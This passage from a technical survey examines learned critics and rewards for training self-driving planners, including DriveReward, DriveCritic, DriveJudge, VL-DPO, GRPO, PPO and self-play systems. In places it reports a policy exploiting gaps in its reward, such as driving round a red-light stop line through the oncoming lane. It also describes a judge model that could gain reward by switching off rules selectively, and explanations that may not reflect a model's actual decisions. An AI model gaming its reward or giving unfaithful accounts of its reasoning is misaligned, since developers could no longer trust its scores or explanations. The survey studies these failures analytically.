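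*The Ethical Decision Head* (2026) describes training of this kind on human comparisons, with r as the sum of the rewards for each step of the drive. *Gen-Drive* uses the same loss, but people did not make the comparisons. Its planner generates several possible futures, each containing the motion of the car and nearby road users, and a reward model scores each one. The reward model takes these motions and a map as input, not images, so it still needs a perception system to supply the scene.

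To obtain training pairs, Huang and colleagues generated 32 varied plans for each of 5,000 scenarios and made 50 comparisons per scenario. A program first checked how much the two plans differed and whether either hit something or left the road. If these checks did not decide between the plans, OpenAI's GPT-4o chose one using a front-camera image, two overhead diagrams of the scene and the coordinates of both plans. In the only example printed with its full reasoning, GPT-4o chose the plan with more variation in speed and direction, describing this as a sign of responsiveness to traffic, although a weaving car could show the same variation. The paper does not measure how often people would make the same choices.

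The reward model still improved the score in closed-loop tests on nuPlan. Following a single generated future scored 0.826. Generating 16 futures and choosing one with the reward model raised the score to 0.851, while choosing with a PDM scorer lowered it to 0.809. Because nuPlan's score is also a formula, these results are evidence that the learned preferences improved driving by nuPlan's rules, but only indirect evidence that people would like the driving.

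*Finetuning Generative Trajectory Model with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Li, Ren and colleagues, 2025) presents TrajHF, which rewards a planned trajectory for being close to the human one. The reward is minus the distance between the two, with equal weight on the average distance and the distance at the end. Despite the "human feedback" in its name, TrajHF trains no model of human preferences and does not use the Bradley–Terry loss. Li, Ren and colleagues used moments when drivers had taken over from the automated system to work out which situations reveal a driving style. From such situations they collected 4,489 clips of "aggressive" driving, such as overtaking a cyclist using the opposite lane.

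This reward is again displacement error, applied to a selected group of drives. Li, Ren and colleagues found that displacement error poorly indicated whether a plan overtakes, so they asked five annotators to compare plans in the final test. The annotators judged that the policy trained on this reward matched the aggressive style as well as or better than the original policy in 75% of cases, compared with 65% for a policy that only imitated the same clips. The 199 test clips were ones where the original policy had clearly missed the intended style.

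### DriveReward: a critic that writes out its scores

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) argued in *DriveReward* that preferences alone are a poor basis for judging driving, because driving has explicit requirements such as avoiding collisions. Their critic, DriveReward-1B, is a vision-language model with about a billion parameters that scores a trajectory on each requirement separately. Its inputs are a front-camera image, a navigation instruction, the car's speed and acceleration, and the trajectory's coordinates. It outputs its reasoning and then the scores, all as text.

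Recorded driving contains too few failures to train such a critic, so Chen and colleagues paired each scene with trajectories from three sources: the human drive, the output of planners, and a bank of drives recorded elsewhere by cars in a similar state of motion. Because a left turn that was safe at one junction may lead into a wall at another, these counterfactual drives provide examples of collisions and departures from the road without real crashes.

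The labels cover seven sub-scores. Five follow NAVSIM's rules for collisions, drivable area, progress, time to collision and comfort. The other two are new:

- *Command following* is 1 if the plan ends within a set sideways distance of where the human drive ended, and 0 otherwise. About 30% of the trajectories fail.
- *Legality* is 0 for running a red light, 0.5 for crossing a solid line and 1 otherwise. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a much larger vision-language model, assigns it after looking at the scene.

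Qwen3.5 also wrote the reasoning that the smaller model, DriveReward-1B, learns to imitate. Qwen3.5 was given the rule scores and an image on which a program had drawn the trajectory and marked any collision or departure from the road. Its reasoning therefore explains scores it already had. DriveReward-1B is not given the markings or the scores.

Training uses the ordinary loss for language models, which rewards predicting the next word of the labelled answer. A second loss is meant to help the critic judge where a list of coordinates would lie on the road in the picture. The critic produces an extra set of internal features, and a small network translates them into the format of VGGT, a model trained to recover three-dimensional structure from images. The second loss is the squared distance between the translated features and VGGT's own.

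On a benchmark of 5,000 samples from NAVSIM's test scenes, Chen and colleagues compared it with a plain model of the same size trained on the same data and with general-purpose models that had no such training:

| Measure | Qwen3, 8 billion parameters, untrained for the task | InternVL3, 1 billion, trained on DriveReward data | DriveReward-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on collisions | 58.8% | 72.2% | 80.6% |
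| Accuracy on drivable area | 62.4% | 75.6% | 81.2% |
| Accuracy on command following | 71.4% | 95.5% | 99.9% |
| Accuracy on legality | 73.8% | 92.2% | 97.6% |
| Average error on progress | 0.55 | 0.34 | 0.23 |

Most of the advantage over the plain model seems to come from the written reasoning. Removing it lowered accuracy on collisions to 71.3%, while removing the geometry loss lowered it only to 79.0% and hardly changed accuracy on drivable area.

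### What the accuracy figures measure

The labels for collisions and drivable area come from annotated boxes and maps, so accuracy on them means agreement with NAVSIM's rules. The critic gets each label wrong about one time in five. Both are gates, and if the errors were independent, the critic would get both right for only 65% of trajectories. Some of the errors are unavoidable with a single forward-facing camera, which cannot show a car alongside when the plan is to change lanes.

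Even the 81% score may overstate how well the model judges drivable area. The six general-purpose models that Chen and colleagues tested all scored between 59% and 64% on this measure, whatever their size. Models would score in that range if about six in ten trajectories stay on the road and the models nearly always answer that they do. In that case, 81% should be compared with a baseline of about 60% rather than zero.

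The progress error of 0.23 changes the PDMS of a plan that passes the gates by almost 10 points out of 100, because progress has a weight of 5/12 in the score. That is about twice the average gap between the chosen candidate and the best one in the experiments by Rao and colleagues.

Legality has the highest accuracy apart from command following, but that figure has the weakest basis. Chen and colleagues describe no separate labelling procedure for the benchmark, so its legality labels presumably come from Qwen3.5, as the training labels do. They don't report having people check these labels. If the labels do come from Qwen3.5, the 97.6% accuracy means that a small model trained to imitate Qwen3.5 usually gives the same answer as Qwen3.5. When Qwen3.5 mistakes a signal for the neighbouring lane's, the small model is marked correct for repeating the mistake.

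Violations are also rare in the data. If 3% of the 5,000 trajectories were illegal, a critic that labelled every trajectory legal would be right 97% of the time but miss all 150 violations. Showing that DriveReward-1B recognises illegal driving would require labels from people who know the traffic rules, as well as the share of violations it catches and the share of trajectories it flags that are actually legal.

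A more practical test is whether the critic can pick the best of several plans. Chen and colleagues had a planner called AdaThinkDrive produce four plans per scene. The planner's normal PDMS was 90.3. Choosing with DriveReward-1B raised it to 90.5, while always choosing the best plan would have given 93.0. The small gain came entirely from progress, which rose from 84.4 to 87.1, while the scores for collisions, drivable area and time to collision all fell slightly. Nearly all of this planner's plans already avoid collisions, and a critic that misjudges one trajectory in five is too inaccurate to find the few that don't.

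## Vision-language models as judges of driving

A rule that measures how far a car strays from its lane can give the same score to a car that moves over to pass roadworks and one that drifts because its planner misjudged the lane. VLMs can often tell these cases apart, because their training data show what roadworks and delivery vans look like and how drivers deal with them. They are worse at geometry, as DriveReward's errors on collisions and road edges suggest.

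Two systems developed wholly or partly at NVIDIA combine rules with a VLM. In DriveCritic, the VLM receives two trajectories and some of their rule scores, and selects the trajectory it rates as better. In DriveJudge, the VLM only selects which rules suit the scene, and a program computes the score from those rules.

### DriveCritic: choosing between two trajectories

DriveCritic is built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open VLM with 7 billion parameters. For each comparison, Song and colleagues give it four inputs:

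- a wide image stitched together from the left-front, front and right-front cameras
- a top-down map of lanes, crossings and nearby road users, drawn once with trajectory A and once with trajectory B
- the car's speed, acceleration and navigation command
- the lane-keeping and progress scores of both trajectories.

The model writes out its reasoning and then answers A or B. Song and colleagues also tried giving it the trajectories as coordinates, drawing them on the camera image, and adding more sub-scores, but these versions were less reliable.

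Each pair contains the human driver's trajectory and one from a fixed vocabulary like Hydra-MDP's. In the lane-keeping pairs, one trajectory fails the lane rule but has a progress score at least 0.2 higher than the other's. The human left the lane in some of these pairs and stayed in it in others. Without this mixture, the model could have learned to always pick the trajectory that fails the rule. In the progress pairs, both trajectories pass every other rule, and the human's progress score is at least 0.2 lower.

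The smaller model first learns to reproduce explanations written by GPT-5, which was given 1,100 pairs with the preferred answer to each. Reinforcement learning follows, with a verifiable reward like those used for mathematics problems. The model writes eight answers for each pair, and a program rewards those that name the labelled trajectory and follow the required format. The algorithm is a variant of GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which makes an answer more likely if its reward is above the average for that pair.

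No person labelled the 4,564 training pairs. In the lane-keeping pairs, Song and colleagues assumed that the human drive was better, and GPT-5 labelled the progress pairs. A person labelled the 1,166 test pairs, with these results:

| Judge | Agreement with the annotator |
|---|---|
| EPDMS | 41.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, untrained | 48.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, reinforcement learning only | 46.4% |
| GPT-5, untrained for the task | 55.2% |
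| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, supervised training only | 64.5% |
| Image classifier trained on the same pairs | 64.8% |
| DriveCritic, both stages | 76.0% |

EPDMS did worse than chance, which is expected because the pairs were chosen to expose its weaknesses. DriveCritic did far better, at 76.0%, but always picking the human drive would score slightly higher, at 78.2%.

GPT-5's result probably understates what it can do. When Song and colleagues gave it instructions based on the annotator's guidelines for the progress pairs, it agreed with the annotator 82% of the time. So part of what DriveCritic gained from training may be knowledge of how this annotator weighs caution against progress, which a strong model can also get from a few paragraphs of instructions.

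Reinforcement learning alone did not improve the untrained model. Its score fell from 48.0% to 46.4%, a difference of about 19 pairs that could be chance. A likely reason is that a guess between two answers earns the reward half the time, so training reinforces whatever reasoning came before a lucky guess. After the supervised stage, the model's reasoning had some connection to the right answer, and reinforcement learning then added more than ten points.

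### Swapping A and B

The two trajectories are labeled A and B at random, so swapping the labels should not change which one wins. Song and colleagues repeated the test with the labels swapped. DriveCritic chose the same trajectory both times in 81.8% of pairs, compared with 74.9% for the untrained model and 55.8% for the image classifier.

The accuracy figures don't reveal this problem, because DriveCritic scored 76.0% in one order and 76.5% in the other. When a verdict changes with the order, one of the two answers must be right, so DriveCritic was right in both orders for about 67% of pairs, wrong in both for about 15%, and dependent on the order for the remaining 18%. A user could ask twice and discard the verdicts that change. About 82% of the remaining verdicts would be right, but each comparison would take twice as much computation, and 18% of pairs would stay undecided.

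Aspects of presentation other than order can also affect a verdict. *Towards Reliable VLM Judges* (2026) tests VLMs in small grid worlds, where a simulator records exactly what happened. The test varies the presentation while keeping the events the same, and separately varies the events, to find out whether a verdict depends on the events rather than on how they are presented.

DriveCritic has two other limitations. Its input covers a single moment, so it can make mistakes when a traffic light is changing. It also outputs a preference between two trajectories rather than a score for each. Finding the best of 64 candidates would take at least 63 comparisons, and the preferences could be circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A.

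### Weak spatial precision

In one example from Sun and colleagues, DriveCritic compared two trajectories and chose the one that people had rejected. Its reasoning wrongly stated that no vehicle was blocking the way ahead and that both trajectories kept to their lane. In another example, a VLM that directly scored driving missed a lane violation during a left turn.

This weakness also appears outside driving. *Seeing Is Not Measuring* (2026) tested VLMs on estimating distances in indoor scans, using a scale on which 1 is a perfect score. Qwen3.5-4B scored 0.46, the version with 2 billion parameters scored 0.21, and the smallest version scored 0. The proposed remedy is to have the VLM call one program that detects the objects in three dimensions and another that computes the distance between them. The object detector's accuracy then became the main limit. *Automated Reward Design for Gran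 Turismo* (2025) found a similar weakness when a VLM judged driving in a racing game. The VLM agreed with human experts much less often when it had only video than when it also had the cars' recorded motion, even though the humans had judged from video alone.

All of these results come from models that newer ones have since outperformed, so the gap may be smaller today. But when the car's positions are available, a program can calculate whether it stayed within half a metre of its lane centre, so there is little reason to have a VLM estimate it.

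### DriveJudge: choosing the rules

DriveJudge uses the VLM to decide whether each of seven EPDMS rules is useful for judging a scene, not to measure the driving. The rules cover collisions, time to collision, drivable area, driving direction, lane keeping, progress and comfort. The VLM receives four successive video frames, each combining the front camera image with a top-down map, with the trajectory drawn on both. It labels each rule "Useful" or "Questionable". The prompt includes guidance, for example that the lane rule can be too strict in roadworks, and an instruction not to judge whether the car broke a rule.

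Sun and colleagues then compute the score as

score = ∏ (g·s + 1 − g) × (Σ g·w·s) / (Σ g·w)

where s is a rule's score between 0 and 1, w is its weight, and g is the VLM's answer, 1 if the rule applies and 0 if it does not. The product covers the collision, drivable-area and direction rules, which are gates, and the sums cover the other four. When g is 0, a gate contributes a factor of 1 and so has no effect, and any other rule drops out of the average.

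Suppose roadworks cover part of the lane. One plan moves over to pass them, failing the lane rule but passing everything else. Another stays in the centre of the lane and creeps forward, covering 65% of the achievable distance. As an illustration, take weights of 5 for progress, 5 for time to collision, 2 for lane keeping and 2 for comfort:

| | Plan that moves over | Plan that creeps forward |
|---|---|---|
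| Lane rule on | 12/14 = 0.857 | 12.25/14 = 0.875 |
| Lane rule off | 12/12 = 1 | 10.25/12 = 0.854 |

With the lane rule on, the creeping plan scores slightly higher than the plan that moves over. Switching the rule off reverses the order. It raises the score of the plan that moves over and slightly lowers the score of the creeping plan, which no longer gets credit for keeping to its lane, so its slow progress counts for more.

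If the first plan also enters the opposite lane, the direction gate affects its score more than the lane rule does. Suppose the plan gets half marks for direction. It then scores 0.43 with both rules on, 0.5 with only the lane rule off, and 1 only if the VLM switches off both. In one published example, a car enters the opposite lane to avoid a construction zone. DriveJudge scored it 1.00, while EPDMS penalised it heavily.

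### Rule labels inferred from human verdicts

Training the VLM requires labels that show which rules apply in each clip. Asking people for seven labels per clip would be expensive, so Sun and colleagues asked only whether the driving was reasonable and inferred the labels from their answers and the rule scores. They labeled a rule as not applicable if people approved a drive that scored low on it, and as applicable in all other cases.

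The limit for a "low score" is 0.9 for the collision and time-to-collision rules, 0.7 for lane keeping and direction, 0.6 for comfort, 0.5 for progress and 0.4 for drivable area. Sun and colleagues tried various limits and kept the ones whose labels produced scores that best matched the human verdicts. When these labels replaced the VLM's answers, the scores matched the verdicts in 93.8% of clips.

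DriveJudge's labels use similar logic to the EPDMS filter, which ignores a rule when the recorded driver breaks it. However, the labels also require people to have approved the drive, so a rule still applies when a careless driver breaks it. After training, the model can judge scenes that people haven't reviewed.

The method labels a rule "does not apply" only when the drive broke it and people approved. If the car in the roadworks example waits in its lane instead, the lane rule gets the label "applies", although the scene is the same. The model must therefore learn to spot a probable violation and predict whether people would accept it. Despite the wording of the prompt, this is closer to judging the drive than to deciding in advance which rules suit the scene.

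### Telling good driving from bad

The first test of DriveJudge uses 1,083 clips that people had judged, of which 23.3% were failures. Accuracy is a poor measure here because approving every clip would be right 76.7% of the time. GPT-5.4 had almost exactly this accuracy when asked to score each clip directly. Sun and colleagues therefore also report AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a randomly chosen good drive scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives an AUC of 50%, and perfect separation gives 100%.

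GPT-5.4 had an AUC of 48.6, Gemini 3.1 had 56.6 and EPDMS had 57.7. DriveJudge had 78.9 with 8 billion parameters and 78.0 with 2 billion, so the larger model added little. When a failure is compared with a good drive, the larger model still scores the failure higher about one time in five.

Tests with parts of the system removed help to show where the improvement comes from. These are the AUC figures, using the smaller version of DriveJudge:

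| Method | Without training | With training |
|---|---|---|
| All rules always on (EPDMS) | 57.7 | – |
| VLM scores the drive directly | 50.1 | 68.7 |
| VLM chooses the rules | 56.1 | 78.0 |
| Simple classifier scores the drive directly | – | 58.4 |
| Simple classifier chooses the rules | – | 55.1 |

Letting an untrained VLM choose the rules worked slightly worse than leaving all the rules on. Its general knowledge of traffic was not enough for it to work out which rules to ignore. Training made the largest difference, adding about 22 points when the VLM chose the rules and 19 when it scored the drive directly. After training, computing the rules with a program added another 9 points.

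The simple classifier performed poorly either way, which Sun and colleagues take as evidence that the task needs a VLM's understanding of context. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because they trained the VLM itself but trained only a single layer of the classifier, on top of fixed image features. A larger network without language might have done better.

DriveJudge also needs the annotated scene, because the rules and the top-down map both use its boxes and lanes. Removing the map lowered the untrained version's AUC from 56.1 to 52.4.

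### Choosing the preferred trajectory

The other test uses pairs from DriveCritic. After supervised training, DriveJudge was trained on these pairs by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 when it gave the preferred trajectory the higher score and 0 otherwise. This raised the smaller version's accuracy from 58.8% to 80.6%. Without the supervised training, reinforcement learning raised accuracy only from 56.4% to 56.5%, a result similar to DriveCritic's. The larger version reached 82.8%, compared with 76.3% for DriveCritic and 56.5% for EPDMS.

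Sun and colleagues had first removed 304 of the 1,166 test pairs as too ambiguous, for example because both trajectories were safe and one crept forward while the other stood still. This also seems to have changed what the test measures, because the removed pairs appear to be the progress pairs in which the annotator preferred the slower human drive. The original set had exactly 304 of those. Displacement error always picks the human drive, whose distance from itself is zero, and it was right on 608 of the 862 remaining pairs (70.5%), which is exactly the number of lane-keeping pairs in which the annotator preferred the human.

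So the filter appears to have removed all the progress pairs in which the slower trajectory was better, and no others. If so, the faster trajectory is right in every remaining progress pair, and the 82.8% does not show whether DriveJudge recognises a good reason to slow down. The comparison with DriveCritic is fair in that both were tested on the same pairs, but DriveJudge was trained on pairs filtered in the same way, while DriveCritic was trained on unfiltered ones.

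Sun and colleagues also used DriveJudge to score eight existing planners on NAVSIM. Every planner scored 6 to 7 points higher than on EPDMS. Some increase is almost inevitable, because DriveJudge can switch off rules that a plan has broken, but Sun and colleagues read it as a sign that rules undervalue sensible driving. Only two planners swapped places in the ranking, and their DriveJudge scores differed by 0.001. Choosing rules by context therefore seems to make little difference when comparing planners on ordinary scenes.

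### When the model switches off the wrong rule

Annotators approved a drive in which the car crosses a double yellow line to pass a stopped truck. The failures include a car that cuts a corner through the opposite lane and another that stays in the opposite lane too long. The direction rule may give all three a low score, so the verdict depends on whether the VLM switches the rule off. If it switches the rule off for the car that cuts the corner, the score omits a real violation.

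Direct scoring by a VLM carries the same risk, but DriveJudge makes that risk easier to check. It records the answers for all seven rules, so a reviewer can list every drive that broke a rule the VLM had switched off, and watch only those. Sun and colleagues do not report how often DriveJudge switched off a rule in clips that annotators had marked as failures, which would be the most direct measure of the risk.

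The risk extends to collisions, because the training labels can switch off the two collision rules even though the prompt describes them as always critical. If people approved a drive that a rule scored as a collision, the label marks that rule as not applicable. This makes sense when a misplaced box caused the apparent collision, but it also trains the model to treat the rule as optional. A developer could keep the collision gate permanently on, but some good drives with labelling errors would then score zero.

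Small VLMs can also be biased toward one answer. *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?* (2026) found that SmolVLM, with 2.2 billion parameters, tended to answer "no" to driving questions whatever the scene, although its overall accuracy was 72.1%. In DriveJudge, a bias toward answering "Questionable" would excuse violations throughout a dataset. Training may remove such a bias, but a single accuracy figure would not reveal it if it remained. The reinforcement learning stage does not prevent it, because the reward depends only on which trajectory gets the higher score. The model can earn that reward by switching off a rule for the preferred plan and leaving it on for the other, whether or not the scene justifies this.

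DriveJudge cannot penalize a violation that none of its seven rules covers, because switching rules off cannot lower the score of a plan that passes them all. The seven rules omit the traffic-light rule from EPDMS. In one of the published failures, a car drives straight through a red light. If that car kept to its lane, hit nothing and drove smoothly at a good pace, it would score 1 regardless of the VLM's output.

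### VLM judges in training

Sun and colleagues tested DriveJudge only in open loop and left its use as a reward for future work. Song and colleagues likewise describe training a planner with DriveCritic as a next step. *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine Tuning Vision Language Action Models* (2026) already uses a related reward. It averages a plan's scores over only the rules that apply to the current scene, adds a small bonus for the share of rules passed, and subtracts a penalty for straying from the expert's recorded action. The penalty limits how far the policy can exploit gaps in the rules, but it also discourages good plans that differ from the recording.

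Other VLM judges have served as rewards. *DriveVLM-RL* (2026) describes an older approach that uses CLIP, a model that turns images and sentences into lists of numbers so that a picture and its description get similar lists. A developer writes a goal such as "the road ahead is clear", and the reward is the similarity between that sentence and the current camera image. This requires no labelled driving data, but a single similarity value contains little information about distance, so stopping two metres behind a lorry may earn almost the same reward as stopping five metres behind it.

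DriveReward provides a more direct test, because Chen and colleagues trained the same policies both with its predicted PDMS and with the PDMS computed by rules. On NAVSIM, the predicted reward gave two policies a little over half the improvement that the rules gave. They then used the critic in the CARLA simulator, although it had learned only from real driving. These are the results on Bench2Drive:

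| Training | Driving score | Routes completed successfully |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 40.2 | 14.5% |
| Reward predicted by DriveReward | 51.4 | 20.8% |
| Reward computed by rules | 55.0 | 25.0% |
| Rules plus DriveReward's scores for legality and command following | 57.1 | 27.2% |

Even an inaccurate critic was much better than no reward. Where rules could be computed, they worked better than the VLM's estimates of them, but the VLM's scores for things the rules did not cover still helped. This is consistent with DriveJudge, which uses programs to judge geometry and a VLM to judge context. The comfort score fell from 42.9 to 19.2 with the predicted reward and to 11.4 with the combined one. On Bench2Drive, this may be partly because the cars spent less time standing still.

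A VLM's choices can also train a policy without a separate reward. In *VL-DPO* (Xu, Jerfel and colleagues, 2026), from Carnegie Mellon University and Waymo, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro picks the best of 12 trajectories that a policy has generated for a scene. It sees a panorama from the past few seconds and a top-down picture of each candidate. Each choice yields 11 pairs, with the chosen trajectory preferred to each of the others. The training method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), minimises

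−log σ(β log(π(chosen)/π₀(chosen)) − β log(π(other)/π₀(other)))

where π is the probability the policy now gives a trajectory, π₀ is the probability it gave before this training, and β is a constant. This is the Bradley–Terry loss with the policy's own change in log-probability in place of a reward model's score.

As a judge, Gemini was only slightly better than the policy itself. Its choices had an average Rater Feedback Score of 7.30, while the policy's most probable trajectories had 7.23. Training on Gemini's choices alone raised the score from 7.29 to 7.44 but increased displacement error from 3.1 to 3.8 metres. Imitating the trajectories that human raters liked best gave 7.84. Adding Gemini's choices to this imitation gave 8.16, compared with 8.01 for adding the raters' own preferences. Xu, Jerfel and colleagues suggest that Gemini's comparisons were more informative, but Gemini also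 supplied 11 pairs per scene while the raters supplied three, so the result does not show that its judgement was better.

Some critics grade a policy's written reasoning instead of its trajectory. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) is a driving model that explains its actions. A large reasoning model grades its explanations, and the grade is one of three parts of the reward. The argument for this is that checking an explanation is easier than writing a good one.

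In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) examined 200 scenes with models from the Alpamayo family. Reinforcement learning often brought the trajectory closer to the human one even when the explanation did not improve or got worse. They trained a critic called Pinocchio to check, for instance, whether the description fits the scene and whether the trajectory carries out the stated intention. Adding Pinocchio to the reward made explanations 4% to 18% more faithful by their measure, depending on the comparison, and the policy responded better to artificially altered scenes. They point out that even a fully consistent explanation may have played no part in the decision. DriveCritic's explanations may also have played no part in its decisions, since it learned from texts that GPT-5 wrote after being given the answer.

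A VLM can also judge its own plan while driving. In *Judge, Then Drive* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a billion-parameter model drafts a trajectory and marks six risks as true or false, including collision, speed and traffic lights. It then suggests a correction, such as slowing to a stop, and produces a revised trajectory. A program wrote the critiques for its 12.9 million training examples by comparing each trajectory with the expert route and checking for collisions, so the standard again comes largely from rules and recorded driving. The system completed 73.3% of Bench2Drive routes successfully, compared with 67.3% for the best earlier systems in the comparison. Yang, Huang and colleagues estimate that the revision closes on average about a tenth of the gap between the draft and the best possible plan.

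## How a critic's score changes a driving policy

A training algorithm converts a plan's score into a change in the policy, because the score alone doesn't show how to drive better. If a plan scores 0.8, the algorithm determines whether to make such plans more or less likely, and by how much. Developers commonly use GRPO to train driving policies, and DriveCritic was trained with a variant of it.

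### From four scores to an update

GRPO needs a policy that can produce different trajectories for the same scene. The policy samples a group of them, and the critic scores each one. The algorithm then gives each trajectory an *advantage*:

advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely the scores are spread. Suppose a policy approaches the parked van and samples four plans:

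| Plan | Score | Score minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass with room to spare | 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.66 |
| Wait for a gap, then pass | 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.66 |
| Pass very slowly | 0.8 | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| Clip the van | 0 | −0.65 | −1.72 |

The mean is 0.65 and the standard deviation is 0.38. Training raises the probability of the first three plans and lowers that of the fourth, with a larger update for plans whose advantage is further from zero.

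The slow plan becomes more likely even though two other plans scored higher, because the crash lowered the mean. If the fourth plan had also scored 0.9, the mean would have been 0.875 and the standard deviation 0.043. The slow plan's advantage would then have been −1.73, almost the same as the crash's advantage in the table. Dividing by the standard deviation discards how far apart the scores are, so a small scoring error can have a large effect when the scores are close. If all four scores are equal, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the scene.

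GRPO also limits each update. Let A be a trajectory's advantage, and let ρ be its probability under the current policy divided by its probability when the policy sampled it. Training maximises the average of

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 0.8, 1.2) × A)

where clip keeps ρ between 0.8 and 1.2. Once a good plan is 20% more likely than before, or a bad one 20% less likely, pushing further gains nothing. The policy then samples new plans, and the critic scores those. Lu and colleagues use these limits in DIAL, a method that trains a policy on their modified Rater Feedback Score (RFS). They also add a small penalty for moving away from the policy they started with.

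The calculation uses only the number the critic returns, so the critic can be a formula, a neural network or a table of human ratings. The drawback is that one number covers the whole trajectory, so the crash's −1.72 counts against every part of it, including a first second that may have been good.

### When the samples are too alike

GRPO can only reinforce plans that the policy produces. A policy trained by imitation learns from one drive per scene, and its samples tend to be near copies of that drive. To test how much this matters, Lu and colleagues picked the plan with the highest RFS from 128 samples for each scene. For four policies trained by imitation, even these plans scored lower on average than the recorded drives, which averaged 8.13.

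DIAL therefore gives the policy an extra input, one of eight intents such as turning left, changing lane or slowing down. During imitation training, a set of rules infers the intent from the shape of the recorded drive. After training, changing the intent produces a different manoeuvre in the same scene. When 128 samples were spread over all eight intents, the best one scored 9.14 on average. For GRPO, the policy samples two plans per intent, so each group of 16 can contain manoeuvres of clearly different quality. On the road, a small classifier would choose the intent.

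On 100 held-out sequences, DIAL's RFS rose from 7.70 to 8.21. Versions that sampled from a single intent peaked lower and had declined by the end of training. Four other planners trained on the same data gained between 0.04 and 0.32. DIAL's result is probably slightly overstated, because Lu and colleagues used the same 100 sequences to choose which saved version of the policy to report. The score rose by 1.26 over all 438 sequences, including the 338 used for training, compared with 0.52 on the held-out ones. Much of the improvement therefore seems specific to scenes the policy was trained on.

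### How often the critic scores, and whose driving

In DIAL, the policy plans once per scene and never faces the situation that a bad plan would have led to. Other training methods differ in when they use the critic and in whose trajectories it scores:

| Method | When the critic scores | Whose trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO on single plans | Once per sampled plan, throughout training | The current policy's |
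| PPO in closed loop | At every time step, throughout training | The current policy's, including the results of its earlier actions |
| Preferred pairs | Usually once, before training | Often those of the policy before this training |
| Distillation | Before or during training | A fixed set, a teacher's, or the planner's own |
| Selection at run time | Each time the car plans | The finished policy's candidates |

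### A reward at every step

*Proximal policy optimisation*, or PPO, is the older algorithm from which GRPO takes its limit on updates. It does not need several plans for the same scene, because it compares what happened with what the value function forecast. In the simplest form, the advantage of an action is

r + γV(next situation) − V(current situation)

where r is the reward for this step, V is the value function's estimate, and γ is the discount factor. Suppose a car is closing on a queue of traffic and the estimate is 0.60. The car brakes, earns a reward of 0.01, and reaches a situation with an estimate of 0.65. If γ is 0.99, the advantage is about 0.05, so braking becomes more likely. The policy gets credit for the moment when it braked, seconds before the crash that it avoided.

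PPO can therefore train a policy on long drives, but it needs a very large number of rewards. In *DriveZero*, the camera-based planner learns from a policy called DriveRL, which drives 110 steps in each of 196,608 simulated scenes before every update. Over 2,400 updates, that comes to about 52 billion rewards in 21 hours. If a VLM took one second per judgement, nearly 700,000 copies would have to run at once to keep up. This is a practical reason to use fast formulas as rewards in closed-loop training at this scale.

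DriveRL averaged 93.01 out of 100 on six nuPlan tests and beat a replay of the human drive in all of them. The comparison is unfair to the human in the three tests with reactive traffic, because the replayed car cannot respond to vehicles that have left their recorded paths. With replayed traffic, DriveRL won by less, between 0.5 and 4 points.

Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, trained a driving policy without recorded drives. In their simulator, GIGAFLOW, a single policy controls every car, lorry, cyclist and pedestrian, an approach called *self-play*. Each of the 38,400 simulated worlds holds up to 150 of these road users. The policy earns reward for reaching goals and keeping to the lane, and is penalised for collisions, running red lights and harsh acceleration. Each road user gets its own random weights for these rewards and penalties,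 and the policy receives the weights as input. The same network therefore learns both cautious and reckless driving, and a developer can later choose the style by changing the weights, without retraining.

A full training run covers 1.6 billion km in under ten days on eight graphics processors. To save computation, the training program discards steps with an advantage close to zero, which make up as much as 80% of the total. Most of these are ordinary driving that the value function already predicts well. The resulting policy beat earlier specialised systems on CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax (a simulator based on Waymo's recordings), and averaged more than 3 million km between incidents in simulation.

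Small details of the reward matter a lot at this scale. Because discounting makes later rewards count for less, waiting at a long red light could reduce a policy's total discounted reward by more than the penalty for running the light. GIGAFLOW therefore keeps lights red for at most ten seconds during training.

In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) tried a similar method with smaller networks and far less simulated driving, on a map of Tartu in Estonia. On one standard set of CARLA routes, the better of their two policies scored 30 out of 100, against 93 for GIGAFLOW. Their reward penalised a car for crossing a stop line at a red light, but the line covered only the lane entering the junction. In about 16% of the 110 red-light violations they inspected, the car had gone round the line through the oncoming lane. In most of the others, the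 car had crossed the line before the light turned red, which CARLA can count as a violation but their reward did not. They also included no penalty for passing a stop sign, and the policy stopped at stop signs only when another vehicle was approaching.

*Announcing OpenGigaflow*, by Charraut, Jaeger and colleagues at the car-parts maker Valeo, KE:SAI and New York University, presents an open-source version of GIGAFLOW that needs one graphics processor instead of eight. Its policies match the benchmark results of GIGAFLOW, DriveZero and *TerraZero* (2026), another system that combines self-play with a GIGAFLOW-style reward.

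These policies receive the positions of other road users directly. Closed-loop training is much slower for a policy that drives from cameras, because the simulator must also produce images. NVIDIA's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training* describes AlpaGym, an open-source framework that trains driving models inside a simulator, so that each steering or braking decision changes what the model observes next.

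### Training on preferred pairs

A policy can also learn from choices between plans, without using the size of the scores. The VL-DPO loss described earlier raises the probability of a chosen plan relative to a rejected one.

Suppose a judge picks the first plan in the table of four. VL-DPO would pair it with each of the others, giving three pairs. All three have equal weight at the start of training, so the loss pushes against waiting for a gap as hard as it pushes against clipping the van. GRPO would have made waiting more likely, because waiting scored 0.9. A developer who has scores as well as choices could avoid this problem by leaving out pairs with similar scores.

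The main attraction is that the judge can be a large, slow model, because it makes only one choice per scene, before training begins. It chooses among plans the policy produced at that point. As training changes the policy, those plans become less typical of its output, and the judge cannot correct new mistakes unless the developer collects new choices. The loss also depends only on relative probabilities, so it can fall even when the chosen plan becomes less likely, as long as the rejected plan's probability falls faster.

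### Distilling scores into a planner

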